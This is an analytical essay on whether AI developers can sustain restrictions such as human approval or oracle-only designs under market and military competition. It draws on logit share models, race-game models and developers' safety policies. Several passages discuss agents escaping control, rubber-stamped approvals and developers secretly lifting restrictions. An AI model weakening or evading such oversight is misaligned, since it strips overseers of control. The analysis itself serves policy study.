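Suppose three firms sell equally good products at the same price, and each has a third of the market. One of them adopts a restriction that makes its product worth 0.2 less to customers, on a scale where the price is 1. Economists often use the logit share rule to estimate what happens next. Firm i's share of the market is

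sᵢ = exp(βvᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βvⱼ)

where vᵢ is what firm i's product is worth to customers after they have paid for it, and β measures how sensitive they are to differences in value.

| Customers' sensitivity (β) | Restricted firm's share | Part of its business lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.0% | 13% |
| 5 | 15.5% | 53% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 81% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 97% |

The same gap on tasks can do a developer little harm or nearly ruin it, depending on β, so the developer needs to know both. It can estimate β from past price changes, because the rule implies that ln(s₁/s₂) = β(v₁ − v₂). For example, if two firms start with equal shares and one has 1.5 times as many customers as the other after cutting its price by 0.1, β is about 4.

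The example resembles the real market. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), Anthropic (40%), OpenAI (27%) and Google (21%) together held almost 90% of the $37 billion market for business customers at the end of 2025, and their models were becoming harder to tell apart. Customers who see little difference between products have less reason to tolerate a restriction on one of them, which suggests a high β.

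The logit rule is crude, though, because it spreads departing customers evenly over the rivals, and in this version nobody leaves the market. If all three firms adopted the same restriction, each would keep its one-third share of the market.

The restricted firm could also keep its share by cutting its price by 0.2, but it would then lose profit instead of customers. The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If a company with those costs cut its price by 20% and sold the same amount, the costs would equal 69% of its revenue.

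Competition among unrestricted firms makes it harder for a restricted firm to keep customers by cutting its price. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to have less pricing power than human agents such as estate agents, partly because software costs almost nothing to copy. If rivals sell an agent that saves a customer $50 and charge only $5 more for it, the restricted firm must cut its price by $45 to keep that customer, and its profit on the sale may be less than that.

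Few customers reconsider their supplier every month. In *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, PitchBook describes Claude Code as so deeply embedded in customers' software pipelines and compliance systems that they won't replace it just because a competitor has a better model. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of 6 to 12 months and expects switching costs to last longer.

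If β is 5 and a fifth of all customers reconsider their supplier each year, the restricted firm's share falls from 33.3% to 29.8% after one year, 24.6% after three and 21.4% after five, instead of dropping to 15.5% immediately. A firm that expects to remove the performance gap within two years might reasonably accept the gradual loss.

But switching costs protect existing business better than new business, and most of the business in this market is new. The Indian Express reports that customers who had spent $100 with Anthropic a year earlier were spending about $900 by September 2026. They could have sent the extra $800 of work to a rival without moving any existing work. If a market grows tenfold, with all the old work staying at its current firm and the new work following the logit rule with a β of 5, the restricted firm ends up with 17.3% of the market.

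Because some customers are so large, losses would come in bigger, less regular steps than the rule suggests. The investment research site Sacra estimates that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing one could cost it around 5% of its revenue. Despite switching costs, customers will leave if the advantage is large enough, as Brookings notes, and in March 2026 the US Department of Defense was considering leaving Anthropic, its preferred AI supplier.

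Some customers may prefer the restricted product. Suppose a quarter of them have auditors who insist on human approval, which adds 0.3 to the product's value for those customers. It is then worth 0.1 more to them than rival products, and with a β of 5 it wins 45% of them. Its total share rises from 15.5% to 23%. Such customers would have to make up about 60% of the market for its total share to return to a third.

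Shahidi and colleagues suggest another way to find customers who would lose little. They expect people to adopt agents sooner when their preferences are simple. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, which an agent can pursue without much guidance. A buyer may care about dozens of things, such as the commute, the schools and the style of the house, and can't easily put them all in an instruction. A tool that shows good options may serve the buyer nearly as well as an agent that chooses one.

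Cost control could attract customers too. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites an AI consultant who said a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. It also quotes an executive who calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". A restricted product that uses less computing, or asks before starting expensive work, might win some of these businesses even if it finishes fewer tasks.

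### The loop from revenue to better models

Losing customers can make the next product worse as well. A developer uses its revenue to buy computing power, trains a better model with it, and earns more revenue from the better model. Suppose all three firms spend the same fraction of their revenue on computing. Each time the restricted firm's spending halves relative to a rival's, its next product falls a further 0.1 behind in value. If the total gap is g in one generation of models, the rival has exp(βg) times as much revenue, and the gap in the next generation is

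g′ = 0.2 + 0.1 × βg / ln 2

| Generation | Restricted firm's share if β = 1 | Restricted firm's share if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 29.0% | 15.5% |
| Second | 28.5% | 8.2% |
| Third | 28.4% | 5.0% |
| Eventually | 28.4% | 1.4% |

The loop has little effect when customers aren't very sensitive. At a β of 5, the firm loses half its business without the loop and nearly all of it with the loop. Above a β of about 6.9, the gap grows without limit. The 0.1 is an invented figure for how much a smaller computing budget harms a developer's models, so a developer would have to estimate the real one.

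Investors can weaken the loop by paying for computing that revenue doesn't cover. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's computing costs were 201% of its revenue. By the end of June 2026, it had raised $141.1 billion and still had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's post on Anthropic's IPO prospectus. A restricted firm with that much money could match its rivals' spending for some time. But investors fund firms because they expect growth, and they might stop once customers left.

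Long contracts, however, make it harder for a developer to wait for the market to change, because it has to pay much of the bill even if restricting its AI drives customers away. The Indian Express cites a tally of up to $807 billion in agreements, some of them conditional, that Anthropic has made for computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade.

Developers also use their own models to build the next ones. On thezvi's reading, this is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Restricting only products would not limit this work, since the developer's own researchers could still use unrestricted agents, but restricting the model itself would slow the research too.

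### How much revenue comes from agents

Anthropic's accounts show how fast its sales have grown, but they don't list revenue from agents separately. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion. About $3.8 billion, or 83%, came from customers who pay for Claude by usage, and $789 million came from subscriptions.

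An agent that works overnight uses much more computing than a person who asks a few questions, so usage-based sales probably include a lot of revenue from agents. But they also include revenue from companies that only send Claude questions through their own software, and they leave out revenue from subscribers who run agents. The 83% is therefore not an estimate of the agents' share.

Claude Code is easier to identify as an agent. The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025) put Claude Code's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a whole year) at over $200 million in July 2025, and PitchBook's 2026 note gives $2.5 billion. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) reports that, over roughly the same period, Anthropic's total annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, and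 credits mainly business adoption and Claude Code.

Claude Code's $2.5 billion is 28% of the first total and 5% of the second. Claude Code was also growing, so its true share depends on the date of the $2.5 billion figure. If that figure is from early in the year, 28% is the better estimate. Both percentages leave out agents that other companies build on Claude, such as the coding tool Cursor, whose annualised revenue had reached $500 million by June 2025.

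Customers also seem to be giving agents larger jobs. Anthropic found that, over seven months, people increasingly used Claude Code for whole pieces of work, such as deploying software and analysing data. By comparing tasks with freelance job postings, it estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25%. If that continues, restricting an AI's ability to act will affect more of what customers pay for.

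A developer that restricted its AI wouldn't necessarily lose all its revenue from agents. Claude Code sold well while human approval was still its default setting, though many users switched the prompts off. If agents bring in 28% of a company's revenue and compulsory approval drives away half of those sales, its revenue falls by 14%. If the company allowed only text answers, it could lose nearly all of the 28%, keeping only the customers who would accept a chat assistant instead.

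Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 also offer some evidence of how quickly customers react to a weaker product. Revenue reached $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. thezvi considers this growth slow for Anthropic and attributes it largely to models that had become less attractive relative to OpenAI's and others', though seasonal effects may have contributed. Falling behind for a quarter therefore seems to have slowed the company's growth without reducing its existing sales. A restriction would be a more lasting disadvantage, and customers who knew it was permanent would have more reason to leave.

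These figures all concern one company that depends heavily on business customers. A developer that earns more from consumers or advertising could lose less.

### Why militaries remove human control

A state that restricts its own AI risks losing a war or its influence over other states. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Chan, Salganik and colleagues argue, like Sotala and Yampolskiy, that one military's use of more independent systems could force others to follow. Chan and colleagues note that the UK's defence AI strategy called AI an area of "geostrategic competition" but set no special oversight for such systems. The strength of the incentive to follow depends on how much human control disadvantages a military in practice.

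The most obvious loss is speed. A missile that travels at 1,000 metres a second and appears 20 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. An operator who needs 30 seconds to check the target can't approve an interception in time, and hiring more operators doesn't help. The automated missile defences that Sotala and Yampolskiy described were a response to this problem.

Human control also depends on communications. If a drone may fire only with its operator's approval and the enemy jams the link between them 40% of the time, the drone can't fire 40% of the time, which gives the enemy a reason to jam more. An enemy can deliberately worsen the handicap a restriction imposes, whereas a commercial rival can exploit the restriction only by selling something better.

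Human approval also requires staff. If each drone needs a decision every ten minutes and each decision takes 30 seconds, one operator can handle 20 drones, and a fleet of 1,000 needs 50 operators on duty. But decisions in a battle tend to come all at once. If every drone needs approval within the same 30 seconds, the fleet needs 1,000 operators, and most of them will have nothing to do the rest of the time. This would be hardest on a state with fewer soldiers than its enemy.

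A military can reduce all these disadvantages without giving up human control entirely. A commander can approve a type of target, an area and a time limit before launch, and the drone can then act within those limits without a link. This restricts the drone less than approving each shot, and the commander can't know in advance what the drone will find. For work that takes days, such as analysing intelligence or planning supplies, using an oracle disadvantages a military little more than it does the chemist with the two-year trial.

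Slower economic growth also weakens a state's strategic position. Suppose two equal states each spend 3% of their output on defence, and one of them limits itself to AI tools. At the median growth rates in Sytsma's model, the restricted state could match its rival's military spending in 2045 by devoting 5% of its output to defence. If its rival's economy were 3.55 times as large, it would need nearly 11%. After only five years at the median rates, the rival's economy would be about 13% larger, and the restricted state could keep up by spending 3.4%. It would therefore have years to respond to slower growth, but in a war it would face the disadvantages of human control immediately.

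## Working out whether restraint can hold without an agreement

A developer that loses customers by restricting its AI might still keep the restriction if dropping it would make a disaster more likely or lead rivals to drop theirs. Race models help identify when this is the case. Each model represents the developers' goals and options with numbers, and its equilibria are the sets of choices from which no developer would gain by changing its own choice alone. Developers in these models usually give up capability or speed for safety, so the performance gap corresponds to the capability a developer loses by restricting its AI.

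### How much safety a lead can support

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. They made three main assumptions:

- Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.
- Only the winner's safety matters. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.
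- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The enmity e is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ. If the follower lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

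s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so its safety is the smaller of 1 and Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety of 0.6. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe without an agreement.

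In this model, each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. If a better design lowered that reduction to k, the follower would have to sacrifice Δ/k of safety to overtake, and the leader's safety would be the smaller of 1 and Δ/(ke). Halving k therefore helps as much as doubling the lead, so a developer benefits from reducing the capability lost to safety even if it can't eliminate the loss.

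Many restrictions are all or nothing. Say that building an oracle instead of an agent lowers capability by 0.2 and raises the chance that the AI works from 60% to 90%. A leader ahead by 0.3 can build the oracle and still win. A leader ahead by only 0.1 that builds an oracle would lose to a follower that builds an agent. But the follower gets 0.6 by building an agent and winning, and 0.9(1 − e) by building an oracle and losing, where e is enmity. If enmity is below one third, the follower prefers to build an oracle and lose, so both teams build oracles without an agreement.

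### More teams, more information and less enmity

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A large μ means that differences in capability matter a lot compared with what a team gains by neglecting safety. With μ at 2, their formulas give these risks:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
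|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams add risk mainly because they shrink the lead. The average gap between the best and second-best of n teams is μ/(n + 1). With μ = 2, that is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. Information about rivals adds risk because a leader with a close rival then knows it must cut safety to stay ahead.

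Both effects have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others, so adding teams can make the race safer. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. When μ and enmity are both low, the race can also be safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own.

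The finding about information concerns how strong the rivals are. It doesn't show whether developers should let rivals see that they are keeping a restriction, because the teams in the model choose their safety levels once, at the same time, and can't respond to one another.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, firms race above a critical market size even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms also shifts some of it from safety to speed.

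Firms can lower enmity by sharing the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge to the model of Armstrong and colleagues: whoever wins donates a share τ of its enormous profits to good causes. If firms think the donations are d times as bad as a disaster, enmity falls from e to

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

Suppose e is 1 and d is 0.2. A pledge of 50% lowers enmity to 0.56, so a lead of 0.3 supports safety of 0.54 instead of 0.3. A pledge of 75% lowers enmity to 0.29, and the same lead supports complete safety.

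Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives up profits alone. They find that firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. The pledge is a contract between companies that doesn't limit what anyone builds. Its main weakness is that a company with enormous profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money.

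### When each side would rather stop if the other does

People often describe the AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that this is true only when the risk of disaster is low. In its model, building superintelligence causes a disaster with probability q. Winning is worth W, and a disaster costs D. If the rival pauses, racing is worth (1 − q)W − qD and pausing is worth 0, so pausing is better when

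q > W / (W + D)

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the risk has to exceed 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if the disaster is 9 times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The table below sets W at 1 and D at 9, and assumes a developer loses 1 if a rival wins.

| Risk of disaster | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Both race | Pause while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
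| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −1.4 |
| 20% | 0 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −2.6 |

At 5%, racing is better whatever the rival does. At 20%, each side wants to do what the other does, so both pausing and both racing are equilibria. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. The post concludes that in a Stag Hunt, an agreement to pause, strictly speaking, needs no enforcement once each side is sure the other will comply.

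How sure each side must be that its rival will pause depends on the risk. At a risk of 20%, a side should pause if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that the rival will. At 11%, just above the level where the game becomes a Stag Hunt, it needs to be 90% sure, because it gains little if both pause and loses a lot if it pauses alone.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two states that may differ in capability. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The outcome depends on how bad the catastrophe is and how far ahead the leader is. Both states may pause, both may race, or each may want to match the other. In a fourth case, the leader prefers to pause even though the laggard races, but pausing doesn't remove the danger from the laggard's AI.

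Two closely matched states are the most likely to race. Pausing becomes more attractive if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if the states are less certain that anyone can build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues take the 15% from surveys in which researchers disagree widely, but a state's decision depends on its own leaders' estimate.

### Adjusting the pace as rivals respond

In the models above, each side chooses once. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a paper from September, two firms can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. Each firm develops at a speed between 0 and 1. Safety research raises the level of capability that is safe, at a fixed speed g below 1. There is a risk of disaster only while the more capable firm is above that level, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Firm i's profit is

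exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. A firm's own progress therefore raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β.

A firm can race at speed 1 or pace itself, which means staying at the safe level and advancing at speed g. If both firms pace themselves, each one's profit growth is lower by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both raced. If one firm paces itself while the other races, its profit growth falls by a larger amount, (1 − g)α. In the paper, the outcome depends on how the effective hazard compares with these two cutoffs. The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safe level as unattractive as the actual, possibly rising risk does.

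| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing is an equilibrium |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing is an equilibrium |

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is ½, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them. If two firms start level at the safe threshold and both pace themselves, each gets 0.4 per unit of initial profit, 16% more than the 0.345 each gets if both race. But a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races gets 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it keeps racing. It would lose 1.5% by slowing down alone, so it keeps racing.

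These rates are easier to judge if one unit of time stands for ten years. Racing then raises a firm's own profit by 20% a year, and its rival's racing lowers that profit by 10%. The cutoffs are disaster risks of 5% and 10% a year. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own lost profits, so firms in this example would keep racing at a 4% annual risk of disaster. Firms that also cared about everyone else's losses would slow down at lower risks.

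Two firms can sustain pacing without a court or treaty if each paces itself as long as the other does and threatens to race forever if the other ever speeds up. But this works only if safety research is close behind capability. Suppose the risk is a constant 9% a year whenever capability is above the safe level. If safety research would need more than about 15 months to catch up, both firms do better by racing than by pausing, because their existing systems stay dangerous during the pause.

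Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. The paper's last version of the model has a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, and rivals see only what a firm has deployed. A firm can therefore race in secret and build a lasting lead before its rival responds. With the same numbers and a constant risk above the safe level, the paper's formulas give these limits:

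| Annual risk of disaster | Longest delay at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 4% | None |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 12% | Any delay |

The limits also depend on the firms' discount rate, which is 30% a year here and makes them rather impatient. When firms can hide their progress, racing is an equilibrium at every level of risk, so they might still race even when the risk is 12%.

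An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can stop only once and for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than when the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from continuing. In one example, the firms stop at a hazard of 0.3 if they always split the market evenly, but may continue until it reaches 0.8 if the more capable firm takes a larger share. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium.

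Faster monitoring can prevent an early stop if each firm is only moderately confident that the other would ever stop. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting, so each may want the other to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, though, stopping becomes self-enforcing again.

### One lab's restraint compared with a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how much one lab can achieve by slowing down alone. In the model, three labs compete during a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Every lab adds to a shared risk of catastrophe, and slower progress leaves more time for safety research.

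When the labs race, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, and the takeoff takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The best common rule for the labs as a group would cut that share to 0.06%, lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

The difference comes from what a lab demands in return for one more month of delay. A racing lab accepts the delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least

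Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The discount rate is multiplied by three because each lab bears only a third of the risk it creates. Under a common rule no lab can gain on the others, and the labs together bear all the risk, so a reduction of 0.25% is enough.

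Gan then held one lab to a lower research share and let its two rivals respond:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe risk if one lab restrains itself | Risk if all three do | Part of the common rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down a little too, though with a different prize they might speed up. One lab's restraint achieves slightly less than a third of what the same restraint by all three would. A similar limit applies to a design restriction. If each lab creates a third of the hazard, and one switches to a perfectly safe oracle while the others carry on as before, the risk falls from 75% to 60%. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that wins with a perfectly safe oracle removes all the risk, because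 only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. So the effect of unilateral restraint depends on whether the leader's success would end the danger from its rivals.

Many of Gan's inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the 50% research share, then chose κ so that racing labs would pick that share. The model therefore estimates how much a common rule would slow an 18-month race, but doesn't predict that such a race will happen. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a racing lab requires about 7 times as much in return for a month's delay as the common rule does, instead of 33 times. If the rule may delay the takeoff by at most 12 months, the risk falls only from 75% to 47%.

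In Gan's model, each lab also chooses one research share for the whole period. A lab can't slow down on condition that its rivals do, or speed up to punish a rival for speeding up, so the model leaves out the threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's September paper. Its results therefore apply to unconditional restraint.

Open publication can replace the common rule in Gan's model. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, they all advance together and none can get ahead. Each lab's research then brings the whole shared risk closer for every lab, including itself, so they slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Real publication would achieve less, because labs publish late, keep some work private and can't stop foreign rivals from reading the findings.

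Rivals abroad limit how long a whole country can hold back alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that starts six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader pauses, the follower runs out of ideas to borrow as it closes the gap, and takes 12 months to catch up. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it takes only 4.4 months. A leader could use that time to test whether a rival will reciprocate.

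In Gan's example, if both countries pause and monitor each other, neither gains by cheating for the first 18.9 months. After that, growing computing power would let a country that cheated get ahead too quickly for the other to respond at an acceptable monitoring cost. It is also an equilibrium throughout for both countries to race.

### How people behaved in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. In this July study, 338 people recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. The points a player earned in a round depended on both choices:

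| Player's choice | Opponent chose Safe | Opponent chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level. The winner then risked losing everything. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. If the players were level, both faced it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), which had language models play the same game, points out that a player who finished behind faced no such risk.

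A player who makes the same choice in every round can expect these totals:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At 10% risk, Unsafe is better whatever the opponent does. At 60% and 90%, a player who always makes the same choice should match the opponent, as in a Stag Hunt. Players at these higher risks often chose Unsafe, even though they had a lot to gain from mutual restraint and could see each other's earlier choices and progress.

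Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The clearest pattern they found afterwards was that people copied their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe.

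The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind was associated with about a one-third increase in the odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant (p = 0.11) when the analysis excluded players' first choices. When only the player in question had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of falling behind was in the opposite direction. Players who were behind did choose Unsafe more often overall, but Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their analysis can't establish cause and effect.

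An important difference between the experiment and an AI race is that a player could leave the risk to a reckless opponent by letting them win, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone. At a maximum risk of 90%, the best response to an opponent who always chose Unsafe was to stay slightly behind. A player who chose Safe once and Unsafe in the remaining rounds could expect about 17 points, compared with 7 for choosing Unsafe in every round.

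Pham and colleagues found that language models played the race very differently from one another, and that a model could recall the rules well but fail to keep track of the state of the game. Simulated players are therefore poor evidence of how executives or officials would behave.

### Whether only a binding agreement would work

In the models, restraint can hold without a binding agreement. A developer can restrain itself unilaterally if its lead is larger than the capability it gives up, or if it would rather lose to a careful rival than win with a dangerous system. Two rivals can also both hold back if each thinks the risk is high enough and can see what the other is doing. These conditions are hard to meet, and a developer that is in a close race and thinks disaster is unlikely won't meet them.

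When each side is better off racing no matter what the other does, a promise to stop is worthless without penalties that change the payoffs. A binding agreement can impose those penalties. National law can too if it covers every serious rival, as it would with the three domestic labs in Gan's model.

Even if each side would stop racing if it expected the other to stop, they can get stuck, because both racing is also an equilibrium. The copying in the experiment suggests that one side's unsafe choice can lead the other to follow. An agreement could help even without penalties, by setting a start date and giving each side a reason to expect the other to comply. A leader could also slow down first, as long as its lead gives it time to see whether the others follow.

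This conclusion depends on having two or three players who respond sensibly to incentives. A single capable developer that would continue whatever its rivals did could make conditional restraint pointless, and so could one whose leaders believe the risk is close to zero.

### Restraint that rivals can't see

Most of these models are about how fast developers move. A limit on design can be easier or harder for rivals to observe than a slower pace, depending on where it applies. If a company sells only an oracle, a rival can buy the product and check whether it acts. A rival can't see whether the company's own researchers have put the same model in a scaffold that lets it act, or how heavily its low-impact agent is penalized for side effects. It also can't see whether the people who approve an agent's actions read the proposals before approving them.

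Suppose two developers each earn 10 a month while both keep a restriction. If one secretly lifts it, that developer earns 14 a month until the other notices. The other then lifts its restriction too, and both earn 8 a month from then on, because customers trust them less and accidents cost more. If the developers discount the future at 1% a month, cheating doesn't pay as long as the other side notices within about 40 months. If they discount at 5% a month, because the market changes so fast that later profits hardly matter, the other side must notice within about 8 months. That limit would be shorter if the cheating developer used the time to build a lasting lead. Rivals might spot an unrestricted product on the day of its release, but might never learn about unrestricted use inside the company.

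Design limits can also be quick to reverse, as Karnofsky's tool would be. A developer that cheats can therefore switch quickly, but so can the developer it has cheated, whereas a lab that has paused its training might need months to catch up. This makes the threat to respond more credible for a design limit than for a slower pace of development, provided that someone detects the cheating.

Hidden restrictions also lead to false accusations. If a rival's product suddenly improves, the rival may have lifted its restriction or may have trained a better model. If any suspected breach ends the restraint permanently, a 2% chance of a mistaken accusation each month gives a 22% chance that the restraint collapses within a year. Developers could instead respond to a suspected breach by lifting their own restriction for only a few months, which would make mistakes less damaging but also weaken the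 deterrent.

Disclosure can weaken or support restraint, depending on what developers reveal. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that learns its rival is close behind often cuts safety. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint is hard to sustain when firms are slow to learn what their rivals are doing. The most useful disclosure would therefore show that a restriction is in place without showing how capable the restricted system is. An outside evaluator working inside each company could in principle report only that the restriction is in place, but the evidence for this may also reveal a good deal about the system.

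## Checking the argument against what developers have done

No leading AI developer sells only an oracle or a low-impact agent, so nobody has seen how customers and rivals would treat a company that did. The available evidence is indirect. It includes companies' policies on what they will do if rivals are less careful, and cases where a company slowed its work, held back a model or cut its models off from the internet. This evidence is mainly relevant to the fourth premise of the argument from competition, that developers respond to losses by loosening their restrictions.

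The closest example in a product is Claude Code. Anthropic made review by a second model the default instead of human approval, much as the argument predicts. But the second model caught many more of the dangerous commands than people did, so customers got a faster agent that was not obviously less safe.

The other acts of restraint also date from 2026.

| Date | What the developer did | How long it lasted |
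|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic held back its Mythos model | About four months |
| August | OpenAI paused some training of models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models | 11 days |
| October | OpenAI began training frontier models without live internet access | Still in force in November |
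| November | Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, to January |
| November | Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to build better ones | Announced as an experiment |

### Policies that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI wrote a version of the competitive argument into its safety policy. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust those safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

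That last condition keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it lets OpenAI lower its safeguards almost to that developer's level. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 on some scale and a rival releases a system at 40, OpenAI could drop to just above 40, provided it met the other conditions. The condition on overall risk is easiest to meet for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon can already get it from the rival. It is much harder to meet for an agent that might escape control, because releasing a second such agent adds another chance of an escape.

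Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has moved in the same direction. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI in a way likely to cause catastrophe. In October 2024 the company added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, it would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

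The third version, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the earlier pledge to pause. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. This is the most direct evidence for the fourth premise, because a developer loosened a commitment and named competition as a reason. Anthropic still said it would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Similarly, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the size of a leader's lead limits how much safety it can adopt without being overtaken.

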